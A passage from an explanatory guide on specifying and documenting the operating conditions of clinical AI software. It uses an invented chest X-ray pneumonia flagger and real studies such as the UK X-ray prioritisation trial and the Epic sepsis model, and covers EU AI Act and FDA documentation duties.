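| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get their scans any earlier, and the two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily have been due to chance. In *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a statement from UCLH BRC, the research centre that supported the trial, Woznitza blames the steps after the report: telling the patient, booking the scan and finding a clinic slot. The national pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients, with or without prioritisation, were scanned in that time.

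In an earlier, smaller study, some of the same researchers had a radiographer report the X-ray at once and send patients directly to a same-day CT scan. Median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Staff and scanners were scarce in that study too. The later trial allowed immediate review but did not require it. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry told patients that they might wait for the result and have a CT scan the same day, "if possible", and much of the benefit depended on this being possible.

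A prompt result can help when somebody is ready to act on it. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in which young people with diabetes received either an AI eye examination during their appointment or an ordinary referral. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those referred.

### Staff time and incentives

The invented hospital wants a radiologist to read every flagged film within an hour. Suppose it takes its 400 daily films between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the radiologist on duty has time for six flagged films an hour. With 56 flags a day, an average of 5.6 arrive each hour, so a staffing condition based on the daily average would be met. But two consecutive hours with ten flags each would leave eight films waiting, and the next flagged film would wait 80 minutes. If flags then arrived at the average rate, the backlog would take 20 hours to clear.

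Even with enough staff, radiologists have a reason to let unflagged films wait if managers judge them by how quickly they read flagged ones. The unflagged films include the two cases of pneumonia a day that the software misses.

Users can also have their own reasons for using a system. Several of the Thai nurses were frustrated that doctors at their clinics dismissed their assessments, and hoped to use the system's results to prove themselves right. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues. Using the results this way could speed up referrals, but a wrong result may also influence a disagreement between colleagues, and an accuracy test does not cover that use.

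### How common the disease is

About one flag in three is correct at the hospital, and fewer would be if pneumonia were rarer. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on prevalence, the share of films that show the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90, the PPV at a prevalence of 5% is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. At 1%, it is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. For 400 films a day, the formula gives these averages:

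| Prevalence | Flags per day | Correct flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 36 | 50% |
| 5% | 56 | 18 | 32% |
| 1% | 43.2 | 3.6 | 8% |

When prevalence falls from 5% to 1%, the number of flags falls by less than a quarter, but the number of correct flags falls by four-fifths. A manager who only counts flags could easily overlook the change. False flags can cause a loss of trust, which Woznitza and colleagues call the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

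High prevalence can produce too many flags. During a winter epidemic, half of them might be correct, but 72 a day is more than the 60 that the radiologist can read. The hospital therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit on prevalence. If its radiologists will accept four wrong flags for each correct one, the PPV must be at least 20%, which requires a prevalence of at least 2.7%. The maximum of 60 flags a day corresponds to a prevalence of 6.25%. With a small margin, the hospital can write "between 3% and 6%".

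A prevalence of 1% is realistic for some uses. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, studied software that can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and had to decide which should move a film up the queue. With 18 selected, sensitivity was 90.8% and specificity 90.0%, almost the same as in the invented example. Assuming that 1% of patients had a detectable cancer, the team calculated a PPV of 8.4%. With 41 selected, sensitivity rose to 97.3%, but the software would have prioritised 38% of films and the PPV would have dropped to 2.6%. Clinicians chose 32 abnormalities, which gave a sensitivity of 95.9% and a PPV of 4.4%.

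Those PPVs are estimates because the team did not follow the 13,802 patients in its referral group to a diagnosis. It measured sensitivity on a separate group of 1,282 cancer patients whose X-ray reports had already described an abnormality, so the measured sensitivity is probably higher than it would be across all cancers.

The formula also treats sensitivity as fixed when prevalence changes, but in practice sensitivity can change too. Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, used photographs of 5,738 Thai patients who were screened twice, two years apart. They simulated a programme in which everyone the software correctly flagged in the first round left for treatment. In the second round, prevalence was 5.1% instead of 12.3%, and the PPV fell from 87% to 69%. The lower prevalence alone would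 have reduced the PPV to about 72%, but sensitivity also fell, from 95% to 90%, probably because the remaining and new cases were harder to see. Successful screening changes the population that is screened next, so a programme's operators should expect to revise the prevalence limit after the first round.

### Finding out how people work

The first step is to observe the work on site, because people in interviews often leave out things they no longer notice. An observer at the hospital should see a night shift and a Monday morning as well as a quiet afternoon, and write down what staff do when something goes wrong. In Thailand, for example, nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing an image that the system had rejected, a step that a flowchart of the intended procedure would not have included.

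Task analysis turns such notes into a sequence of steps, each with a person, a time and whatever that person needs to proceed. At the invented hospital, one film might go like this:

- 9:00: the radiographer takes the film.
- 9:07: the software flags it.
- 9:50: the radiologist reads it and confirms pneumonia.
- 14:00: the ward doctor sees the report on the afternoon round and prescribes an antibiotic.

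Without the flag, the radiologist would have read the film at 11:30, and the patient would still have received the antibiotic at 14:00. From this analysis, the hospital learns before paying for the software that the afternoon round is the step to change.

Interviews can explain why people do what the observer saw. They should include patients, who know things that staff may not, such as whether they can get a day off work for a second appointment. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a companion study to the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, combined site visits and staff interviews with workshops for patient groups. NIST recommends trying prototypes with users early and continuously, and comparing the population a system was intended for with the one it is actually used on.

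A silent trial then runs the software on live cases without showing anyone the output, so the test can't affect care and staff can't adjust their work to the software. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026), a children's hospital stored predictions of length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months and compared them with the actual stays. A six-week silent trial of the X-ray software would cover 16,800 films and about 840 cases of pneumonia. The hospital could count how many files don't record the patient's posture, how many flags arrive in the busiest hour, and how many appear when no radiologist is on duty.

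During silent use, the hospital could not learn whether radiologists hurry to flagged films, because they would see no flags. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) similarly notes that silent use cannot directly establish whether pathologists' workload or reporting time falls. To see how radiologists respond to flags, the hospital needs a short, supervised period of live use, with an observer present again.

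Silent trials vary widely in practice. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) included 75 articles, most of them strong on technical measures and weaker on users and workplaces. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes the lack of guidance as concerning. A deployer should therefore ask what a vendor means by "silent trial" before accepting one as evidence.

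### Statements that somebody can check

"Adequate staffing" and "appropriate training" are useless as conditions, since two honest people could disagree about whether the hospital meets them. A usable statement specifies who does what, by when, and which record would show a failure. The hospital might turn its findings into these:

| Finding | Stated condition | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff take some weekend films | Only radiographers who have passed the positioning course take films for the software | Rota and training register |
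| Flags appear late when the network is busy | The flag appears within five minutes of the film | Time stamps |
| Flagged films wait during meetings | A radiologist reads every flagged film within an hour | Time stamps |
| Some unflagged films wait overnight | A radiologist reads every unflagged film the same day | Time stamps |
| Ward doctors see reports only on the afternoon round | The radiologist phones the ward about each confirmed pneumonia | Call log |
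| Pneumonia is rarer in summer | Between 3% and 6% of films each quarter show pneumonia | Final diagnoses |

Because the third condition applies to every film, a single film read after 61 minutes would breach it. Staff soon ignore a limit they breach every day, so the hospital could instead require that 95% of films be read within an hour and all within three hours.

Users' trust in a system is harder to specify, but their behavior gives evidence of it. If radiologists used to open flagged films two hours sooner than unflagged ones and now open them only ten minutes sooner, they have probably stopped relying on the flag. The hospital can set a minimum for this difference.

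### Whether context carries over to another institution

A second hospital might want to adopt the software along with the first hospital's list of conditions. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue against moving systems between social settings in this way, a mistake they call the "portability trap". Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this by grouping problems by task. Predicting loan defaults and predicting reoffending both count as classification, so the same method seems to suit both.

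Selbst and colleagues' main example is a risk score that judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A developer might guarantee that racial disparity in treatment stays below a certain level if courts use particular thresholds. But judges follow the score only some of the time, and may depart from it in biased ways, so the guarantee can fail even if the software works as designed. To make it hold, the developer would have to model how the judges in a particular court behave. The resulting system would fit that court but might not fit another. Selbst and colleagues add that technical methods for adapting a model to new data don't solve the problem, because they represent context only as a shift in the statistics of inputs and labels.

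The argument is conceptual and concerns fairness, so only evidence can show how far it extends to an X-ray program. That evidence is mixed. Rejection rates ranged from 8% to 39% within the Thai programme, which suggests that context can vary a great deal even under one health ministry. But Woznitza and colleagues found no significant benefit at any of their five trusts, which included large and small hospitals in different parts of England. A sixth English trust with the same shortage of CT appointments should probably expect the same result. The second hospital can reuse the first one's list as questions, but it has to answer them for its own staff and patients.

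A harder objection is that nobody could finish the list. A hospital's work depends on habits, friendships and unwritten rules, and many of these change once the hospital starts using the software. Selbst and colleagues want developers to include people and institutions when they define a system, and they accept that this can be an enormous task. Trying to list everything would also make the document too long for anyone to check.

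In practice, the record needs only the assumptions whose failure would change the decision to deploy. Suppose that without the software every film waits four hours for a radiologist. With it, flagged films wait one hour and unflagged ones four and a half. If the software flags 18 of the day's 20 pneumonia patients, the 20 wait (18 × 1 + 2 × 4.5) / 20 = 1.35 hours on average. If a radiologist leaves and flagged films wait four hours, the average rises to 4.05 hours, and the hospital is paying for software that no longer helps these patients. The record should therefore include how long flagged films are assumed to wait.

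If flagged films still wait one hour but unflagged films wait 16 hours, until the next morning, the average wait is 2.5 hours. That is still shorter than the four hours patients would wait without the software, but the two patients it missed wait four times as long. The hospital has to judge whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, same-day reading of unflagged films should also be a stated condition. The make of the radiologists' screens can probably be left out, unless a poor screen would make them miss what the software flagged.

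This test works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. The hospital is more likely to notice them if it asks the night staff and the porters as well as the head of radiology, and repeats the questions a few months after the software goes live. It should also measure the time from film to first antibiotic, which the software was supposed to shorten, because a failure that nobody thought to write down may still show up in that measurement.

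## Writing the record, and what the law requires in it

The hospital now has five lines of technical limits, a list of conditions for its staff and a performance limit. A record puts these in one document, with the evidence for each limit and how it will be checked. It should serve a radiographer who wants to know whether a patient qualifies, an engineer programming the checks, and an assessor who arrives two years later and has met none of the people involved.

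### What each field contains

Most fields need only a line or two:

- Intended use: the task, the patients, and what somebody does with the output.
- Stated conditions: each limit as a value or a list, with its unit.
- Exclusions: each type of case that the system must not handle.
- Assumptions about people and workplace: who does what, and how soon.
- Evidence: the test or calculation behind each limit.
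- Performance limits: the measure, the worst acceptable value, and how often somebody calculates it.
- Untested regions: cases for which nobody has results.
- Observation: how somebody will notice that a condition no longer holds.
- Owner: a person with the authority to change the record or stop the system.
- Version and date: for the software and for the record itself.

People often confuse exclusions with untested regions. An exclusion is a decision to rule out certain conditions, but a system can also be untested in some of the conditions its record includes. The woman with her heart on the right side of her chest fits the stated conditions, yet the system was not tested on patients like her. If the record lists that gap, the hospital can decide whether to accept the risk. NIST similarly advises organisations to document the risks they will not measure and to justify leaving them out.

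Each limit needs its own evidence because an overall figure can hide weaker performance under particular conditions. Suppose the developer tested version 2.1 of the X-ray software on 2,500 films, 500 of which showed pneumonia, and the software flagged 450 of those 500, a sensitivity of 0.90. It flagged 362 of 400 cases on scanner A (0.905) and 88 of 100 on scanner B (0.88). Because scanner B had only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity, roughly the range of true values compatible with the result, runs from 0.80 to 0.93. That range extends below the hospital's minimum of 0.85, so the evidence that the software meets the minimum on scanner B is much weaker than the overall figure suggests. The record should give the number of cases as well as the percentage.

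### A record for the X-ray software

The hospital's record fits on a page:

```
System         Chest X-ray flagging software, version 2.1
Intended use   Flag suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays of standing
               adults, so that a radiologist reads those films sooner
Not for        Deciding that an unflagged film is normal
Untested       Heart on the right side; detectors with dead pixels
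               (accepted: a radiologist reads every film)
Missing data   Treat an empty field as outside the limits
Owner          Head of radiology
Record         Version 4, 1 September 2026; review by 1 March 2027
```

| Condition or limit | Evidence | How the hospital checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Age at least 18 | Developer's test: adults only | Age in the image file |
| Patient upright | Developer's test: upright films only | Posture in the image file |
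| Scanner A or B | Sensitivity 0.905 on A (400 cases) and 0.88 on B (100 cases) | Scanner model in the image file |
| Nobody over 75 on scanner B | No such patients in the test | Age and scanner model together |
| No previous removal of a lung | No such patients in the test | Question on the X-ray request form |
| At least 50% of pneumonia cases are severe | Calculation: below 45%, sensitivity falls under 0.85 | Radiologist's grading, each month |
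| 3% to 6% of films show pneumonia | Calculation from radiologists' time and tolerance for wrong flags | Final diagnoses, each quarter |
| A radiologist reads 95% of flagged films within an hour and all within three | Supervised live use: 96% within an hour | Time stamps |
| A radiologist reads unflagged films the same day | Time stamps from the previous year | Time stamps |
| Sensitivity at least 0.85 | 0.90 in the developer's test, with 70% severe cases | Final diagnoses, each month |

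The developer can fill in the first five rows, but most of the others need facts that only the hospital has. Some checks are also more reliable than others. Software can read the age on every film, but the question about lung surgery depends on a busy doctor answering it correctly. The hospital could compare 50 request forms a year with the patients' surgical histories to see how often the answer is wrong.

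### Model cards, datasheets and other forms

NIST recommends two existing formats for documenting tests, the model card and the datasheet. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short document that covers a trained model's intended use, test data, results for different groups and known caveats. A datasheet covers why a dataset's creators made it, how they collected and labelled the data, and which uses suit it.

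| Form | Describes | Main reader | What the hospital would still have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | Developers who may reuse it | Workplace, and checks in operation |
| Datasheet | A dataset | People who train or test models | Performance, and nearly everything about use |
| Instructions for use | A finished product | The deployer | Local staffing, prevalence and the hospital's own limits |
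| Machine-readable specification | Conditions and ranges | Simulation and monitoring software | Reasons, evidence and an owner |

Published model cards often lack the parts that matter most for operating conditions. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the finding may not apply to regulated products, but it gives deployers a reason to read a card's limitations section first.

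A machine-readable specification has the opposite weakness, because it can give complete and precise ranges without recording how anyone arrived at them. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026) points out that ASAM's OpenODD project does not deal with managing datasets or checking what they cover. Rabe also describes a proposal by Lauer and colleagues to write conditions in Gherkin, a "given, when, then" format used by software testers. The hospital could write, "Given a patient over 75, when the film comes from scanner B, then hold it back," which a radiographer can read and a programmer can turn into a test.

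The page-long record doesn't replace the developer's instructions, model card or datasheet. The hospital can attach these to the record and refer to them in the evidence column.

### Tracing each condition to its data and tests

A reference such as "developer's test" is useful only if somebody can follow it. Engineers call this traceability, and it should work in both directions. An assessor should be able to go from a condition to the films that support it, and the developer from a film to the conditions that depend on it.

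Rabe proposes a way to do this for cars and drones. The developer first describes the ODD in ordinary language, then picks out its dimensions, such as road type and weather. From these, the developer builds scenarios that each combine the vehicle's own motion, other moving objects and the environment. The developer removes combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. A "support function" then links each scenario to the recorded data that show it. Finally, the developer removes data that the scenarios do not need and collects more for scenarios that lack it.

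Rabe names three properties to check: completeness (whether the data cover the ODD), sufficient support (whether each scenario has a minimum amount of data) and distribution (whether the data represent the ODD without bias).

For the X-ray software, two scanners, two age bands and two degrees of severity make eight scenarios. The exclusion of patients over 75 on scanner B removes two. The 500 pneumonia cases in the developer's test might divide like this:

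| Scanner and age | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| A, 18 to 75 | 200 | 100 |
| A, over 75 | 82 | 18 |
| B, 18 to 75 | 68 | 32 |

Every scenario has some cases, so the test set is complete. If the developer requires at least 30 cases per scenario, mild pneumonia in patients over 75 does not have enough support. The distribution may also be wrong for a particular hospital, such as one whose walk-in clinic sees many mild cases.

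The links also help when the data turns out to contain errors. Suppose the developer learns that one clinic mislabelled 60 of the 100 pneumonia cases from scanner B. The links let the developer see at once that only 40 sound cases support the use of that scanner, and warn every hospital that relies on it. Without the links, somebody would have to search old test files and might not realise that the error affects a stated condition.

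Ten conditions with three bands each produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, scenarios, far more than the films in the test. The developer therefore has to choose the few that could plausibly change performance, which takes the same expert judgement as setting the limits. Removing training films that fall outside the stated conditions is also risky, because the model may learn something useful from them. It is safer to apply the scenarios strictly to test data and more loosely to training data.

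Rabe's paper is a plan for a doctoral thesis. Rabe expects the method to shrink datasets without harming performance, but lists the experiments on three public driving datasets as future work. The hospital's supplier doesn't need those results to use the links, and would get most of the benefit from a spreadsheet with one row per film and a column for each condition.

### What developers must document under the EU AI Act

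The European Union's AI Act will require much of this record for systems it classes as high-risk. The X-ray software would almost certainly be one, because it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 11* requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. For a medical device, one set of documents has to satisfy both the AI Act and the device rules. *Annex IV* lists the contents, including the system's intended purpose and version, the origin of its training data, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

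This documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess products. The deployer receives a different document, the instructions for use, whose contents appear in *Article 13*. The two lists overlap, but the instructions contain less evidence:

| Part of the record | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Required | Required |
| Specifications for inputs | "As appropriate" | "When appropriate" |
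| Evidence | Test logs and signed reports | Tested level of accuracy |
| Accuracy for particular groups | Required | "When appropriate" |
| People | Measures for human oversight | Measures for human oversight |
| Monitoring | The provider's monitoring plan | How to collect and interpret logs, "where relevant" |
| Version | Version and its relation to earlier ones | Not on the list |

A hospital could therefore receive instructions that meet the minimum list but don't identify the version the developer tested. The hospital should ask for the version number and the test reports themselves.

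*Article 15* requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the measures used for it, in the instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but sets no minimum score, so a sensitivity of 0.85 remains the hospital's own choice. The instructions must also cover known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. This nearly requires the provider to list condition limits, but a developer who never tested the software on bedside films may not know how it performs on them. Neither list explicitly requires the provider to name the cases it did not test.

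### Deployers' duties and monitoring after sale

Hospitals and other deployers have their own duties under Article 26. They must use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor its operation. If they control the input data, they must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

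Six months of logs may be too little for some operating conditions. The X-ray record sets a limit on the share of films that show pneumonia, which rises in winter and falls in summer. To compare one winter with the next, the hospital needs at least a year of logs.

*Article 72* also requires providers to monitor a system throughout its lifetime by collecting and analysing data on its performance. They must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance on this plan, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027.

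### When the EU duties apply

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council used *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices belong to the later group, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

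The start date of the monitoring duties in Article 72 is less clear. The amendment postpones parts of Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, in *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, therefore treats the duty as having applied to AI in regulated products since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2028 for the rules on these products. The later date seems the better reading, because the postponed parts include both the rule that classifies a system as high-risk and the requirements the provider would have to monitor it against. A cautious provider would still have a plan ready earlier, and the medical-device rules already require makers to monitor their products after sale.

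Older systems may be exempt from the Act's requirements for much longer. Under the 2026 amendment, a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital that buys the X-ray software in 2029 could therefore receive it without the documents in Article 11. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

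The rules may change again before 2028. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where equivalent product rules can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those articles cover the technical documentation and the instructions for use, but not the deployer's duties or the provider's monitoring. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes a further proposal from December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. A hospital that needs a record now has little reason to wait, since it needs the same facts to use the software safely under any of these rules.

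### US rules for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. Under federal regulations, the software's intended use depends on the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from their advertising and statements as well as from the label. If a company writes "standing adults" on the label but promotes the software for patients in intensive care, it may have created a second intended use that needs its own authorisation.

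The X-ray software would probably fall under section 892.2080 of the device regulations, which covers software that triages radiology images. The manufacturer must describe in the labelling:

- the patients for whom the device is meant
- the intended users and their training
- compatible imaging hardware and the requirements for input images
- situations in which the device may fail or perform below its expected level
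- the performance tests, with confidence intervals and separate results for factors such as imaging equipment.

These duties are binding, and for this type of product they are more specific than the EU's list for instructions. Meeting them would give the hospital nearly all the evidence it needs for the first five rows of its record.

The FDA has relied more on advice for monitoring devices in use. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, it recommended that manufacturers who use performance monitoring to control a risk describe their monitoring plan when they apply for authorisation. The draft also included an example model card. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of such devices in real use. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but the agency can require monitoring of a particular device, for instance as a condition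 of approval.

| Rule or advice | Who it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: documentation, instructions and declared accuracy | Provider | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 |
| AI Act: use, oversight and logs | Deployer | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 |
| AI Act: monitoring after sale | Provider | Binding; August 2028 on the Commission's timeline |
| Commission's template for a monitoring plan | Provider | Voluntary; due September 2027 |
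| US device regulations on labelling | Manufacturer | Binding now |
| FDA draft guidance of January 2025 | Manufacturer | Advice |
| NIST Playbook | Any organisation | Voluntary |

### Gaps between developer and deployer

These rules divide the work between organisations that hold different information. The developer has the test films and knows how the software changed between versions, while the hospital has the final diagnoses, which serve as labels. Under Article 72, the provider must analyse performance data that deployers "may" provide. Under Article 26, deployers must inform providers "where relevant", which does not clearly require them to send every diagnosis. The developer could therefore have a monitoring plan but lack the labels to carry it out. The contract should specify which results the hospital sends, how often, and how it protects patients' privacy.

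In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser to deployers of high-risk systems describes a recurring belief among deployers that their duties are "the vendor's job". The hospital must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use, so if the developer writes only "monitor performance regularly", the hospital can follow the instructions without ever comparing a flag with a diagnosis.

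Exclusions create a different problem because the developer writes them but the hospital has to apply them. A developer can easily add "not for patients with a previous lung operation", and the line may protect it if something goes wrong. The hospital then has to ask 400 patients a day whether they have had one. The developer must say when it has no evidence for a group of patients, but the hospital should see each exclusion before it buys the software and agree on how it will check it. If no check is practical, the developer should test the software on those patients, or the hospital should treat them as an untested region and decide openly whether to accept the risk.

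The conditions at the hospital will also differ from those of the developer's test, and NIST advises organisations to document the differences. For example, the developer may have tested only films taken by experienced radiographers, while agency staff take some of the hospital's weekend films. Neither organisation will notice this unless somebody compares the two settings in detail, and the hospital is better placed to do so because it can observe its own staff.

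A hospital that changes the software itself, for example by retraining the model for bedside films, could become the provider of the new system under the AI Act and take on the developer's duties. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one, including by telling it about known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

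### How an assessor finds a poor record

An assessor can find the most common faults without understanding the model. A good way to start is to go through each condition in the record and ask a member of staff to show how they would know if that condition were broken.

Limits such as "good image quality" and "normal workload" are too vague to check. The hospital can replace them with measurable limits, such as a minimum contrast or a maximum of 60 flags a day, or remove them. Leaving a vague limit in the record does harm because the hospital may wrongly believe that it has dealt with blurred films.

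Other limits are clear, but nobody checks whether they are followed. The assessor can look for these by tracing 20 recent films through the records. If the posture field is empty on six of them and the software processed all six, the limit on posture is not being enforced. The assessor can also submit a film labelled as a 12-year-old's to a test copy of the system and see whether the software holds it back. For the exclusion of patients with a lung removed, the assessor can identify these patients from surgical records and check whether the software processed any of their films.

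Evidence from another version is harder to spot, since the numbers may look perfectly good. The assessor should compare the version number on the running software with the one on the test report, and should not accept a matching overall score as a substitute. Suppose the developer retrains the software and releases version 2.2, which flags 99% of severe cases and 69% of mild ones. On the original test mix its sensitivity is the same as before:

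0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.69 = 0.90

At the walk-in clinic, where only 30% of cases are severe, version 2.1 had a sensitivity of 0.82. Version 2.2 does worse:

0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.78

The new version falls below the hospital's performance limit when severe cases make up less than about 53% of the total, compared with 45% for the old version. The record requires only 50%, so the hospital could meet that condition and still have a sensitivity of 0.84, which is below the limit. Before it installs version 2.2, the hospital needs the new results for severe and mild cases, and has to recalculate the minimum share of severe cases.

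## Testing inside the limits, at their edges and beyond them

The hospital has to test version 2.2 to get its new figures for severe and mild cases, and it can take most of the test plan from the record. The stated conditions determine which films to include, the condition limits show where to look for problems, and the performance limit is the score to reach.

The developer starts by removing films that lie outside the stated conditions. It can't assume there are none, because in aviation about a third of the images in a public runway training set lay outside the specified ranges. Suppose the X-ray test set holds 600 films with pneumonia, 500 from standing patients and 100 from patients in bed, and the software flags 450 of the first group and 60 of the second. The combined detection rate is 0.85, but the rate is 0.90 for standing patients and 0.60 for those in bed. The developer also has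 to remove films from patients whose images were used to train the model, because models usually score higher on their own training data.

The developer then sorts the remaining films into groups. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of two commercial chest X-ray programs at two NHS institutions, grouped films by sex, age, inpatient or outpatient status, the direction of the X-ray beam, season and visible image artefacts, because the researchers expected these to affect performance. A continuous quantity such as age must be divided into bands. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, suggests dividing groups until the failure rate is probably the same for every case within each one. For example, a group that mixes severe and mild pneumonia clearly needs splitting. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anybody can do this systematically,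 but the rule is still useful.

A random sample will contain few cases near the limits. Among 500 pneumonia patients, there might be five aged 18 to 20, so the developer has to look for more. The results for this age group should be reported separately so that the extra cases don't distort the overall figure.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

NIST asks organisations to check three forms of validity under Measure 2.5. Construct validity means that the test measures the concept it claims to measure. If the label for each film is the radiologist's report, the test measures agreement with radiologists, and the software gets no credit for finding a pneumonia that they missed. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which one program's sensitivity was 69.6% when the labels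 came from CT scans and 82.7% when they came from what readers could see on the X-ray. A hospital interested in missed disease needs the lower figure. A limit of 0.85 means little unless the record includes the type of label it refers to.

Internal validity means that no other factor explains the result. Suppose most of the pneumonia films came from scanner A in the emergency department and most of the healthy ones from scanner B in an outpatient clinic. A model could then score well by telling the scanners apart. Calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for each scanner would expose this.

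External validity means that a result holds beyond the conditions of the original work, for example at a hospital with older patients. Good results at the developer's own sites can't establish it, no matter how many films are tested.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

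In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on their own hospital's records. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019, with sepsis in 2,552, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the counts were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

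The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Much of the gap between Epic's accuracy figures and the University of Michigan's is a matter of construct validity. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of public health agencies and discarded scores that came after treatment began. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but it measured something different, which is less useful to a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors notice sepsis.

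The Epic sepsis model also performed inconsistently across several outside evaluations, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

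Those figures no longer apply to many hospitals, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that each site can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, run silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

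The second version is clearly better, but hospitals need different alert thresholds. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so Michigan would detect fewer than 60% with Emory's threshold. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Detecting 60% of the other 70% means a useful warning in only about 42% of all cases. A hospital should therefore list a prompt blood count among the model's operating conditions.

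Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at nine hospitals and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. Under the definition that gave 0.89, when only sepsis within eight hours of each score counted, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that records "AUC 0.89" should also record the definition, the type of unit and the time window, or nobody will be able to repeat the measurement.

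### Combinations of conditions

The X-ray developer might want to vary five conditions: age, severity, body size, exposure and the patient's position at the scanner. With three levels of each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

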